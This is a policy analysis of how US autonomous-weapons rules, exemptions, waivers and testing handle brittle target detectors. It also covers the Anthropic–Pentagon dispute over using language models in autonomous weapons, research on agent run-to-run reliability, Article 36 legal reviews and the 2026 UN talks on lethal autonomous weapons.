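A time-critical attack leaves very little time to respond, and a saturation attack sends more drones or missiles than the defenders can deal with one by one. The operator of an exempt defensive weapon must be able to stop it before it does unacceptable damage, which is hardest during these attacks. If 30 drones approach a base within a minute, one supervisor has an average of two seconds to check how the weapon has labelled each one. The argument for the exemption is that the base might otherwise have no effective defence.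 Dozens of armed forces already use missile defences of this kind, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022).

That argument is weaker for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, since nobody on board is in danger. Yet their exemption is broader, because it isn't limited to time-critical or saturation attacks. A jammer doesn't need a supervisor to be exempt. Jammers are less dangerous than missiles, but jamming the wrong drone could still make it fall on somebody.

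### The same detector without the review

The Army's hypothetical munition originally had a detector that labelled 2 per cent of civilian trucks as missile launchers. If the Army added a radio link and had an operator select every target, the munition would be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, even with the same detector.

How much safer the munition would be depends on how many wrong labels the operators reject. If they rejected 90 per cent, it would attack 0.2 per cent of trucks, about as few as the finished autonomous version did. If they rejected only half, it would attack 1 per cent. The exemption applies in both cases, and no senior official has to check how many the operators reject.

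A base-defence weapon can fire without anyone confirming what its detector has identified. If a gun's detector mistakes a light aircraft for an attack drone, the gun will fire unless the supervisor notices in time.

### The duties that remain

Exempt weapons still need developmental and operational testing and have to meet the requirements for robust AI and rapid reprogramming. The service that owns the weapon has to watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that require more tests. It also has to conduct a legal review when it buys or modifies the weapon, and certify that the operators have been trained.

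An exemption mainly removes a check by people outside the military service responsible for the weapon. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, approves test plans only for the largest programmes and others that it chooses to oversee. A cheap exempt drone may therefore have neither a senior review nor a test plan approved by anyone outside the service. The department wants programmes to document why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding, but the Directive doesn't require them to send that document to the senior reviewers.

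A waiver can cover more dangerous weapons than the exemptions do, including an unsupervised munition that searches a road. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs or any of the three under secretaries involved in the reviews may request one. The Deputy Secretary can then waive both approvals and their criteria. The general requirements to test the weapon and review its legality still apply. The Directive does not define urgent need, set an expiry date for waivers or require a senior review after the emergency.

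It is unclear how often this has happened. In 2019, a spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo senior review. Breaking Defense noted that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or that every one that did had received a waiver.

### The dispute over the boundary

Some of the confusion about which weapons need review comes from inside the Pentagon. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who was responsible for counter-drone requirements, said that existing policy required a person to authorise each engagement. In his CSIS article, Gregory Allen replied that no such rule existed and that the policy expressly exempted the kind of weapon Pelini was working on.

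The 2023 text has no such rule either. But in June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the Directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe how the armed forces usually operate, but the Directive doesn't require it. The mistake matters for testing because a team that assumes an operator will approve every shot has little reason to measure what the weapon does without one.

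Tan, writing in July 2026, focuses on the "specific target group" that an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select. In Tan's example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt them one by one. Tan thinks this would arguably break the link to the human judgement behind the original order.

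While the tanks are together, their number and position help confirm that the drones have found the right objects. Once the tanks scatter, the drones depend much more on the detector to tell a tank under a tree from a tractor. The swarm is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review if the Pentagon regards the search for the scattered tanks as part of the original order, but it needs that review if the Pentagon regards the search as a new selection of targets. Tan wants the Pentagon to say how tightly bounded a target group must be.

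In its assessment of the 2023 text, Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, criticised the Pentagon for keeping the waiver, for not making clear who decides whether a weapon needs review, and for leaving "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined. It also objected to the new definition of unintended engagement, which covers force "against" unintended targets, whereas the 2012 version covered force "resulting in damage to" them. Human Rights Watch feared that the change would leave out indirect harm, such as the effects on civilians of damage to infrastructure. A Pentagon official replied that the change was meant to broaden the definition.

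The two versions give the same result when a detector mislabels a truck, because the weapon uses force against the truck and damages it. The new text still counts unacceptable collateral damage. The objections to the waiver and to the unclear responsibility for decisions matter more for brittleness, because they concern whether anyone outside the programme sees the test results.

The Pentagon avoids a fixed standard mainly because the right amount of human judgement depends on where the weapon operates. Tan cites a 2016 US statement that described the wording as deliberately vague for this reason. Michael Horowitz, who ran the office responsible for the Directive, told Breaking Defense in January 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". An article in Lawfare similarly describes it as a trigger for extra scrutiny. A former official whose office rewrote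 the Directive writes in War on the Rocks that the military reason for keeping autonomy available is that jamming in Ukraine can disrupt drones that rely on a remote pilot.

These are good reasons not to require the same level of human control for a ship's gun and a munition over a road. The Pentagon could still publish worked examples, including hard ones such as the scattered tanks. Allen proposed a handbook to clarify which weapons need review.

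### The argument over speed

People who want faster approval argue that delay also leads to deaths. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth calls small uncrewed systems "the defining threat of our time", and the Pentagon is dealing with a surge of unauthorised drones over US bases. An enemy who changes frequencies, decoys or tactics every few weeks can make a weapon obsolete while officials are still approving it. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon buys new technology at a "lagging pace" and is slow to apply battlefield lessons. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be out of date within six months and must account for what adversaries are about to introduce.

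As a rough illustration, suppose drones kill one person every two months at a base, and a new weapon would have stopped them all. During three more months of testing, drones would kill 1.5 people on average. If a hidden fault in the detector would eventually kill ten people, the extra tests save lives overall only if there is more than a 15 per cent chance that they reveal such a fault and engineers then correct it. Nobody knows that chance before testing, so people disagree about it. Someone who has watched drones hit a base is likely to put it low, perhaps much lower than someone who has studied the Patriot losses would.

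The opposing argument is that a programme in a hurry will drop the tests most likely to find brittle behaviour. It will probably keep a demonstration against 20 hostile drones, which is short and persuasive and tests what commanders care about most. But that demonstration includes no light aircraft or friendly drones, so it can't show how often the weapon would attack them. Measuring that takes many trials in which the weapon should do nothing. If a team cuts these trials from 300 to 50 and sees no wrong attacks, the upper bound on the error rate rises from about 1 per cent to about 6 per cent. The search for worst cases is also easy to cut, because nobody can say in advance what it will find.

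Senator Ruben Gallego fears that the Pentagon will "move so fast" that it puts policies into effect without thinking through the consequences. Horowitz is less worried and told NOTUS that the military can be trusted to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that work, but the pressure on Hawley's team to support the 2006 Patriot software is a reason for caution.

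Some approvals can be sped up without reducing testing. Allen suggested that senior reviewers approve a programme's process for collecting new data and testing retrained models, and specify which changes would need another review. Engineers could then respond to a new decoy within days if the tests were quick. Commanders can also limit early use while testing continues, for example by having an operator confirm every shot if attacks are slow enough to allow it.

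### What the official measures change

The biggest change to testing began in May 2025, when Hegseth issued a memorandum ordering DOT&E to shrink from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader), saying that some of its work was redundant. The proposed budget cut could shrink it further. The armed services run most operational tests themselves, so the number of tests need not fall. But fewer people outside the services will be available to notice when a test plan includes no search for worst cases.

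The June 2026 White House memorandum orders changes to the Directive but doesn't itself alter the exemptions or the waiver. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. That would stop a supplier from quietly sending a retrained detector to weapons in the field, and would give the government a natural point at which to demand new tests. The White House also wants a plan for computing resources that includes a test range for national security AI, if Congress provides the money. A classified annex may contain further rules.

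The same month, Hegseth created the post of a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems, who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership, Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* in early July. Nothing made public about the post indicates that it removes the senior review.

Hegseth's counter-drone directive, dated 28 September and released on 2 October, affects approval more directly. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials who review or approve counter-drone requests must treat delay as an operational risk. Much of the directive concerns radio frequencies and network permissions. It aims to cut network approval from months to days or weeks, but only for "tested, validated systems", so the faster network approval should not reduce testing.

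The provisions on weapon safety reviews are harder to judge. A joint task force, JIATF-401, will keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures. With this store, a second base might not have to repeat work on the same launcher or explosive. Reusing an assessment of a learned detector would be riskier, because a model that was safe at a desert base may mislabel objects against a forest or a city skyline.

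A corrected version followed on 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. Under the correction, completed legal reviews also go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The correction drops a line about who would help coordinate a "fielding review". According to a footnote, the aim was to remove references to a particular deputy general counsel, so the deletion is weak evidence that the Pentagon has abolished any review.

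The reporting rule may have more effect in practice. An official who holds back a weapon because its detector sometimes labels light aircraft as drones now creates a record of inaction. Vincent describes no similar record for an official who approves the weapon too early. Many of the weapons the rule covers are also already exempt from senior review because they are jammers or supervised base defences, so the safety review may be one of the few remaining occasions to ask about the detector.

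The planned Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that Hegseth announced on 30 September, could raise a different problem. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, describes the command as a response to an acquisition system that cannot keep up with technology. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon planned to talk to Congress by the end of December 2026 about the command's powers to buy equipment. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the planners expect Hegseth to delegate existing powers.

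The 2023 text makes the military departments, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command responsible for testing weapons, reviewing their legality and submitting them for senior review. It does not list the new command, which did not yet exist. The command must still follow the Directive, which applies to every part of the department. But if the command begins to buy its own weapons, the Pentagon will need to specify who submits them for review and who tests them.

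### The rules approved by a Senate panel

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence policy bill that would write the existing senior review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by changing its own policy. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would also require weapons to allow human supervision and intervention, provide a fail-safe means of manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection. The Association does not mention any change to the waiver for urgent need.

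The records would help with brittleness in particular, because testers could replay the input that led to a wrong label. The draft would also create a central store of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If operators reject nine wrong labels for every one they accept, counting the rejected labels as near misses gives engineers ten times as many errors to study. Some weapons could have difficulty meeting the supervision rule. For example, a munition designed to search for targets without a radio link might fail it if supervision has to continue after launch.

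On testing, the draft would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt and are robust enough to minimise failures. This wording is close to the Directive's and comes with no published error rate. The change would also give the office more work, though it has only about half the staff it had in early 2025.

The House Armed Services Committee told the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating the Directive, but left more of the decisions to the department. The full House passed its version of the bill on 22 July.

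None of these rules had become law by 8 December 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text based on the two bills. Its announcement did not say what had happened to the rules on autonomous weapons. The House also released a text, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not settled all their differences. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons that physically destroy small drones. Many of those weapons would be supervised while defending bases, so they could be exempt from senior review.

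## The dispute over language models in autonomous weapons

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its language models, called Claude, in fully autonomous weapons, saying that they were not reliable enough. A language model writes text by predicting one word or part of a word at a time. With suitable software it can also search files, write code and send commands to other programs. Claude was already running on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon replied mainly that a supplier should not set such limits, and said much less about reliability.

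### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He meant weapons that select and engage targets with no human in the loop at all. His definition is narrower than the one in Directive 3000.09, which also covers a supervised base-defence gun.

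Amodei did not oppose fully autonomous weapons in principle. He thought they might prove critical to national defence, but that they needed guardrails that did not yet exist. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

By then Anthropic was asking for two exceptions to an otherwise broad permission, one for fully autonomous weapons and one for mass surveillance of Americans. It opposed the two uses for different reasons. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Claude, like all AI models, can "behave unpredictably", and an error in lethal autonomous warfare could contribute to the deaths of US troops or civilians.

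Anthropic knows its models well, and companies rarely call their own products unfit for something a large customer wants, so there is reason to take Amodei's judgement seriously. But he gave no error rate and described no test of Claude in a weapon, and he was speaking about the models of early 2026.

### The Pentagon's answer

The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses", a demand it first made in September 2025, according to Anthropic. In *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*, Salcedo (2026) quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as writing that the department "will not let any company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, similarly said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) that Congress, the president and the agencies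 should make policy. He added that the department already had many rules on autonomy.

In a podcast covered by SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Michael also objected to relying on individual exceptions because he could not predict every use of AI for the next 20 years. He said he had given Anthropic scenarios such as a hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond and a drone swarm attacking a base, and that the company had offered an exception for each. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that Anthropic had also suggested he call whenever he needed another exception. Anthropic called that claim "patently false".

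Pentagon officials gave different impressions of whether they wanted such weapons. AP quoted Parnell as saying the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". About a week later, Michael told Pirate Wires that Golden Dome, a planned missile defence partly based in space, would have to be automated because people could not aim and fire in the 90 seconds available. The two statements are compatible if a person supervises the defence or sets its limits in advance.

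Michael wanted a partner for autonomous systems "because someday it'll be real", and added that early versions were beginning to appear. He did not say that Claude was ready to control a weapon. His position is close to Amodei's view that the technology was promising but immature.

### Reliability and the right to set limits

Someone can agree with Anthropic about the model's reliability and still think that the government, not a supplier, should decide how to use it. A person who thinks the model is reliable enough can also defend a company's right to refuse a sale. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and may choose other contractors.

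Even if Claude were permitted for all lawful uses, a weapon that used it would still need testing and usually a senior review, in which Michael himself has a vote before development. But the Directive sets no maximum error rate, so a lawful use could still be unreliable.

Anthropic's exception would have been a firmer but cruder barrier, because it would have excluded Claude from fully autonomous weapons regardless of its test results. A contract could instead make permission depend on those results, but the two sides would then have to agree on the tests and the passing score.

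After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk in March, which shut it out of defence contracts. Michael had argued in a memorandum that the company wanted an "operational veto" over the armed forces. Anthropic replied that once Claude is running on classified systems, the company cannot see how the military uses it and cannot change it or switch it off. The company would therefore not learn of Claude's errors there unless the government reported them.

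A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. At a hearing four months earlier, the two judges in the majority had suggested that AI's unpredictability helped to justify it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The full court had not yet decided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) thought it would probably agree, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

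### Why identical inputs can give different answers

A test team can normally reproduce an image detector's label if it has the exact frame the detector received, but a language model may give different answers to the same input.

At each step the model gives every possible next word a score *z*. Software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a word at random according to them:

P(word *i*) = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

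*T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose a model reads a scout's description of a vehicle and has to answer "truck" or "launcher", which have scores of 2 and 1. It answers "launcher" 27 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and 12 per cent of the time at 0.5. At zero, the software always takes the word with the highest score, here "truck".

A language model's output can still vary somewhat at temperature zero. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, attribute this to computing conditions. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding. How a chip schedules its work can have the same effect.

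Rounding very rarely changes an image detector's label. It is just as rare for it to change any one word from a language model, but a long answer contains many words. If two words are close enough to swap at one step in 2,000, the chance of at least one swap in an answer of 1,000 words is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

Many swaps only replace a word with a synonym. But each word the model generates depends on the earlier ones, so a swap near the beginning can lead to a different conclusion.

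The wording of the request is another source of variation, one that an ordinary image detector does not have. "Report any launchers in the valley" and "List all the launchers you can find in the valley" mean the same thing, but they are different inputs, so the model may return different lists. Altering a few pixels can similarly flip a detector's label, but wording varies even without an enemy or bad weather, because two officers will rarely phrase a request identically.

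### Experiments with repeated runs

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model worked as an agent, choosing its own actions to complete 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model ran every task five times, for a total of 955 runs per model before any rewording.

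The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do not let users change this setting, so they ran with their suppliers' defaults. The variation in their outputs may therefore come from random word choice as well as computing conditions.

For each task, the researchers calculated the share of runs that succeeded, *p̂*. Their consistency score is the average over all tasks of

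(2*p̂* − 1)²

Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, four give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the score measures repeatability rather than success.

Consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest models did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues also combined consistency, robustness and predictability into a measure of overall reliability, which rose only slightly over 24 months of releases despite large gains in accuracy. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of solving a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.

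The researchers also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of every task. Models differed widely in how much accuracy they lost, and the newest generally lost somewhat less. This sensitivity to phrasing is surprising because most models handled failed tools and changed data formats well.

The measure of sensitivity to wording is accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in this ratio. If rewording made an agent fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, the ratio would be 1 even though 20 results had changed. A military test team would want to count the changes in each direction.

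Airline bookings and web research are very different from targeting, and the researchers tried only one agent design per benchmark, so their results can't give an error rate for a weapon. The results are still good evidence that an agent may fail a task it has already completed once.

### What a 90 per cent success rate means

If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of success on every run and the runs are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is

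0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

An average of 90 per cent over many tasks can also hide a different pattern. The table shows the chance that an agent succeeds in all eight runs of a randomly chosen task.

| How the 90% average comes about | Chance of eight successes |
|---|---|
| It succeeds in 90% of runs of every task | 43% |
| It always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds in 80% of runs on the rest | 58% |
| It always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the other | 90% |

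Failures confined to certain tasks are easier to manage than scattered ones, as with target detectors. An agent that failed at random would have to succeed in about 98.7 per cent of runs to have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding in eight runs in a row.

Five runs are too few to show how consistently an agent performs a single task. An agent with a 90 per cent success rate has a 59 per cent chance of passing all five and looking perfectly consistent. Averaging over many tasks makes the overall score more reliable, but a team that wants to approve an agent for one job has to test it on that job many more times.

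### How small differences grow

An agent's output at one step becomes part of its input at the next. A planning agent might search for reports about a vehicle, decide what the vehicle is, choose a drone and draft an order. In one run, it might open a scout's report first and describe the vehicle as a timber truck. In another, it might start with last week's list of launcher sites and describe the same vehicle as a probable launcher. It then chooses the drone and drafts the order based on that description.

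Suppose two runs have a 5 per cent chance of diverging at each step and never come back together. After 20 steps, 64 per cent of such pairs will have diverged. Real agents sometimes recover, for example by checking an earlier result against a second report, so the differences may not keep growing.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (August 2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, consider how this affects military testing. Their paper reviews 240 documented testing practices and includes no repeated runs of its own. They identify eight assumptions behind the usual methods, including that behaviour is repeatable and that test evidence stays current, and conclude that agents weaken all eight. An agent that keeps a memory, for example, may behave differently from one week to the next even if nobody has updated it.

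Richard and colleagues think testers could still support narrow claims, such as that an agent stays within software limits on a well-defined mission and that its behavior varies by a known amount between runs. They also recommend setting conditions under which the evidence expires. An approving official would then have to keep reconsidering the decision to field the agent, as the Pentagon would after retraining a target detector.

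### What fixed settings can remove

A team that controls the computer can remove most of the variation between identical runs. It can set the temperature to zero, or record the random numbers the software used and reuse them. It can also keep the hardware, the software version and the order of the arithmetic the same. This is much harder when a supplier runs the model on shared servers. The team also has to save everything the agent read during the run, because a search of a live database may return different results the next day.

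With fixed settings, a model that mistakes a description of a timber truck for a launcher will repeat the mistake every time it is given the same input. Its answer may still change when an officer rewords the request, a new report arrives or the agent adds something to its memory. Testers therefore have to vary the wording and the order of the reports deliberately, as they vary inputs in simulation.

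Designers may want to keep some of the variation between runs. If a model is right in 90 per cent of runs and its errors are independent, the majority answer from five runs is right 99.1 per cent of the time. An operator can also treat disagreement between runs as a reason to look more closely. But as with an ensemble of detectors, a majority vote does not correct shared errors, and it takes more computing than a single run.

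### Planning aids and weapons

The known military uses of language models are in analysis and planning. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Breaking Defense, that Claude had helped plan the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. According to Richard and colleagues, the Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026, and its AI agents are meant to search intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options.

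None of these accounts shows a language model selecting a target and releasing a weapon by itself. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public evidence of such a system, although a classified one could exist.

Michael's scenarios do not show that the Pentagon needs a language model in its defensive weapons. They are better arguments for autonomy in those weapons than for putting Claude in them. A laser defending a base has to pick out drones from sensor data within seconds, and a missile defence has to tell warheads from decoys. Specialised software could do both jobs, and Patriot has long classified and engaged targets automatically without a language model.

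A planning aid can still contribute to an unintended engagement. If it puts the wrong building on a target list and an officer approves the list without checking it, a missile that works perfectly will hit the wrong building. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90 per cent success rate may be useful when a person reviews its work but unacceptable when it acts alone. Review helps only if the person actually checks the work, and Richard and colleagues warn that agents can leave operators with less time to intervene and a poorer understanding of what the system is doing.

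Directive 3000.09 applies to weapon systems, so planning software that only suggests targets probably does not need review by the three senior officials. The Pentagon could therefore use a language model whose outputs vary widely from run to run in target planning without those officials seeing its test results.

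## Legal weapon reviews and the United Nations talks

The US senior review is one country's policy, but more than 170 countries have a treaty duty to check whether a new weapon is lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a country that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

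The treaty binds Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and reviews its weapons under its own policy. India, Israel and Turkey have not joined. Countries outside the treaty still must not use weapons that customary law forbids, so they also have good reason to review their weapons.

Article 36 lets each country decide how to review weapons. It does not require governments to publish their reviews, and no international body checks them. Reviewers normally consider a weapon's expected use, so a weapon isn't unlawful just because somebody could misuse it.

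A reviewer checks whether a specific treaty bans the weapon and whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering. For a weapon with a learned target detector, the harder questions come from the ban on indiscriminate attacks in Article 51. The reviewer asks whether a commander can direct the weapon at a specific military target and whether its effects can be limited as the law requires. If the answer to either question is no in every circumstance, the weapon is unlawful.

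Other rules apply to each attack. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A reviewer can't make these judgments years ahead, but can ask whether commanders will know enough about the weapon to make them.

### What a lawyer needs to know about a detector

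Suppose a detector correctly labels 97 per cent of 1,000 test pictures, of which 900 show missile launchers and 100 show buses. If all 30 errors were missed launchers, the detector never mistook a bus for a target. If all 30 were buses labelled as launchers, a weapon relying on the detector would attack 30 per cent of the buses it encountered. The average accuracy is the same in both cases, but the second detector would be very hard to defend in a legal review.

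The law doesn't demand perfect accuracy, and armies lawfully use guns whose shells scatter. If half of a gun's shells land within 100 metres of the aim point and the scatter follows a circular normal distribution, the share that land more than *r* metres away is

2^(−(*r*/100)²)

One round in 16 lands more than 200 metres from the aim point, one in 512 lands more than 300 metres away, and about one in 65,000 lands more than 400 metres away. A commander who knows this can keep the aim point 400 metres from a village.

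A detector's errors have no such relation to distance. A munition that mistakes a bus for a launcher may hit the bus precisely, anywhere in its search area. If the detector is brittle, the commander also can't tell which buses are at risk by looking at them.

The lawyer therefore needs to know how often the detector labels protected objects as targets, for each kind of object and each set of conditions the military expects. The lawyer also needs to know how much those rates rise when testers alter the images by about as much as images vary from one flight to the next, and whether the wrong labels last long enough for the weapon to fire.

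Article 36 requires states to determine whether a weapon's use would be prohibited in some or all circumstances, so the pattern of errors matters. The lawyer can rule out use in low sun if all the errors occur then, but can only limit where the military uses the weapon if the errors are scattered across all light and weather conditions. International law sets no maximum error rate, so two careful lawyers could disagree about the same results.

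### The British process

In Britain, military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre carry out Article 36 reviews. They give advice at several stages while the ministry develops or buys a weapon, so an early objection can still change the design.

Much of the technical evidence on AI should come from work done under a separate policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the ministry published in November 2024. It covers AI throughout British defence, including non-weapon software, from planning to use. It gives project teams instructions for applying five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022, and makes named senior officers responsible for compliance in their parts of the ministry.

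Of the five principles, reliability is the most relevant to brittleness. AI systems must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" and perform as expected within acceptable limits. The ministry also wants teams to review and test those limits regularly, particularly when a system learns and changes or when the armed forces use it in a new setting.

Retraining a detector changes it, and moving it from desert to forest changes its setting, so both should lead to more testing. In the United States, a retrained weapon needs another senior review only if it differs "substantially" from the approved one. The British principle has no such threshold, but it calls only for tests, not a new decision by senior officials.

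The principle does not set an error rate. A British team building the Army's hypothetical munition would have to propose its own limit, for example that the detector may label no more than one civilian truck in 500 as a launcher, and show that the detector meets it. As with American design requirements, a limit on average accuracy alone would not make the team measure sensitivity to small changes. The lawyers at the doctrine centre might then be the first to ask for that measurement, if they knew enough about learned models.

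Britain opposes AI weapons that operate without meaningful human involvement during their life cycle. That involvement can include setting the limits within which the weapon works, so Britain's position does not automatically rule out a munition that attacks without an operator watching.

### How "predictable" and "reliable" left the UN text

Countries have discussed common rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts specific weapons through separate protocols. The parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) drafted elements of a possible agreement but did not decide whether the agreement would be binding.

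The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of 18 December, would prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapon systems if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. The draft does not contain the words "predictable" or "reliable". Under the draft, states are to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and to test the weapons, including in realistic simulations.

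The experts also wanted legal reviews, and a further review after any modification with a significant impact on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. "Significant" is open to some interpretation, but retraining that led a weapon to attack more trucks would be hard to dismiss as insignificant.

The next version, the July 2026 draft, was stricter. It would have required states to ensure that the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets were "adequately predictable and reliable", according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The draft also called for traceability, explainability and testing in "realistic and variable" environments. The predictability requirement came close to a rule on brittleness, because a state would struggle to call a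 detector adequately predictable if an unnoticeable change in the picture could make it identify a bus as a target.

Some governments objected that the terms were not agreed in humanitarian law and had no shared meaning. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, reported these objections on 3 September and tried to keep the paragraph by clarifying what it required, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session. Switzerland said any further dilution could put the whole package at risk.

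On the last day, US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation. They removed the requirement for predictable and reliable operation and a provision for people to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) adds that the final version dropped explainability, traceability and all references to design and development. Dropping the references to design and development matters because developers can measure and reduce brittleness much more easily before a weapon enters service.

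The experts adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September. It still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply. In den Bosch told a later meeting that the report's measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

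That requirement still gives testers a reason to measure sensitivity, because nobody can understand the effects of a munition over a busy road without knowing how often it would attack the traffic. But claiming that commanders understand a weapon is easier than showing that its targeting functions are predictable and reliable. Turkey also said in a statement published by the United Nations that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law.

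### The November 2026 review conference

The next decision fell to a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. In October, 50 states led by Ireland proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. France and Germany joined the proposal, but Britain did not. By the middle of the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots put support for a binding agreement at 98 states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

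*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. It began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. During the last night it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and at about 2 a.m. it became a mandate to negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Both had been removed by 3.30 a.m., and the states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

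Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States, and so does JURIST in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The headline of ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the outcome as more talks with no firm commitment.

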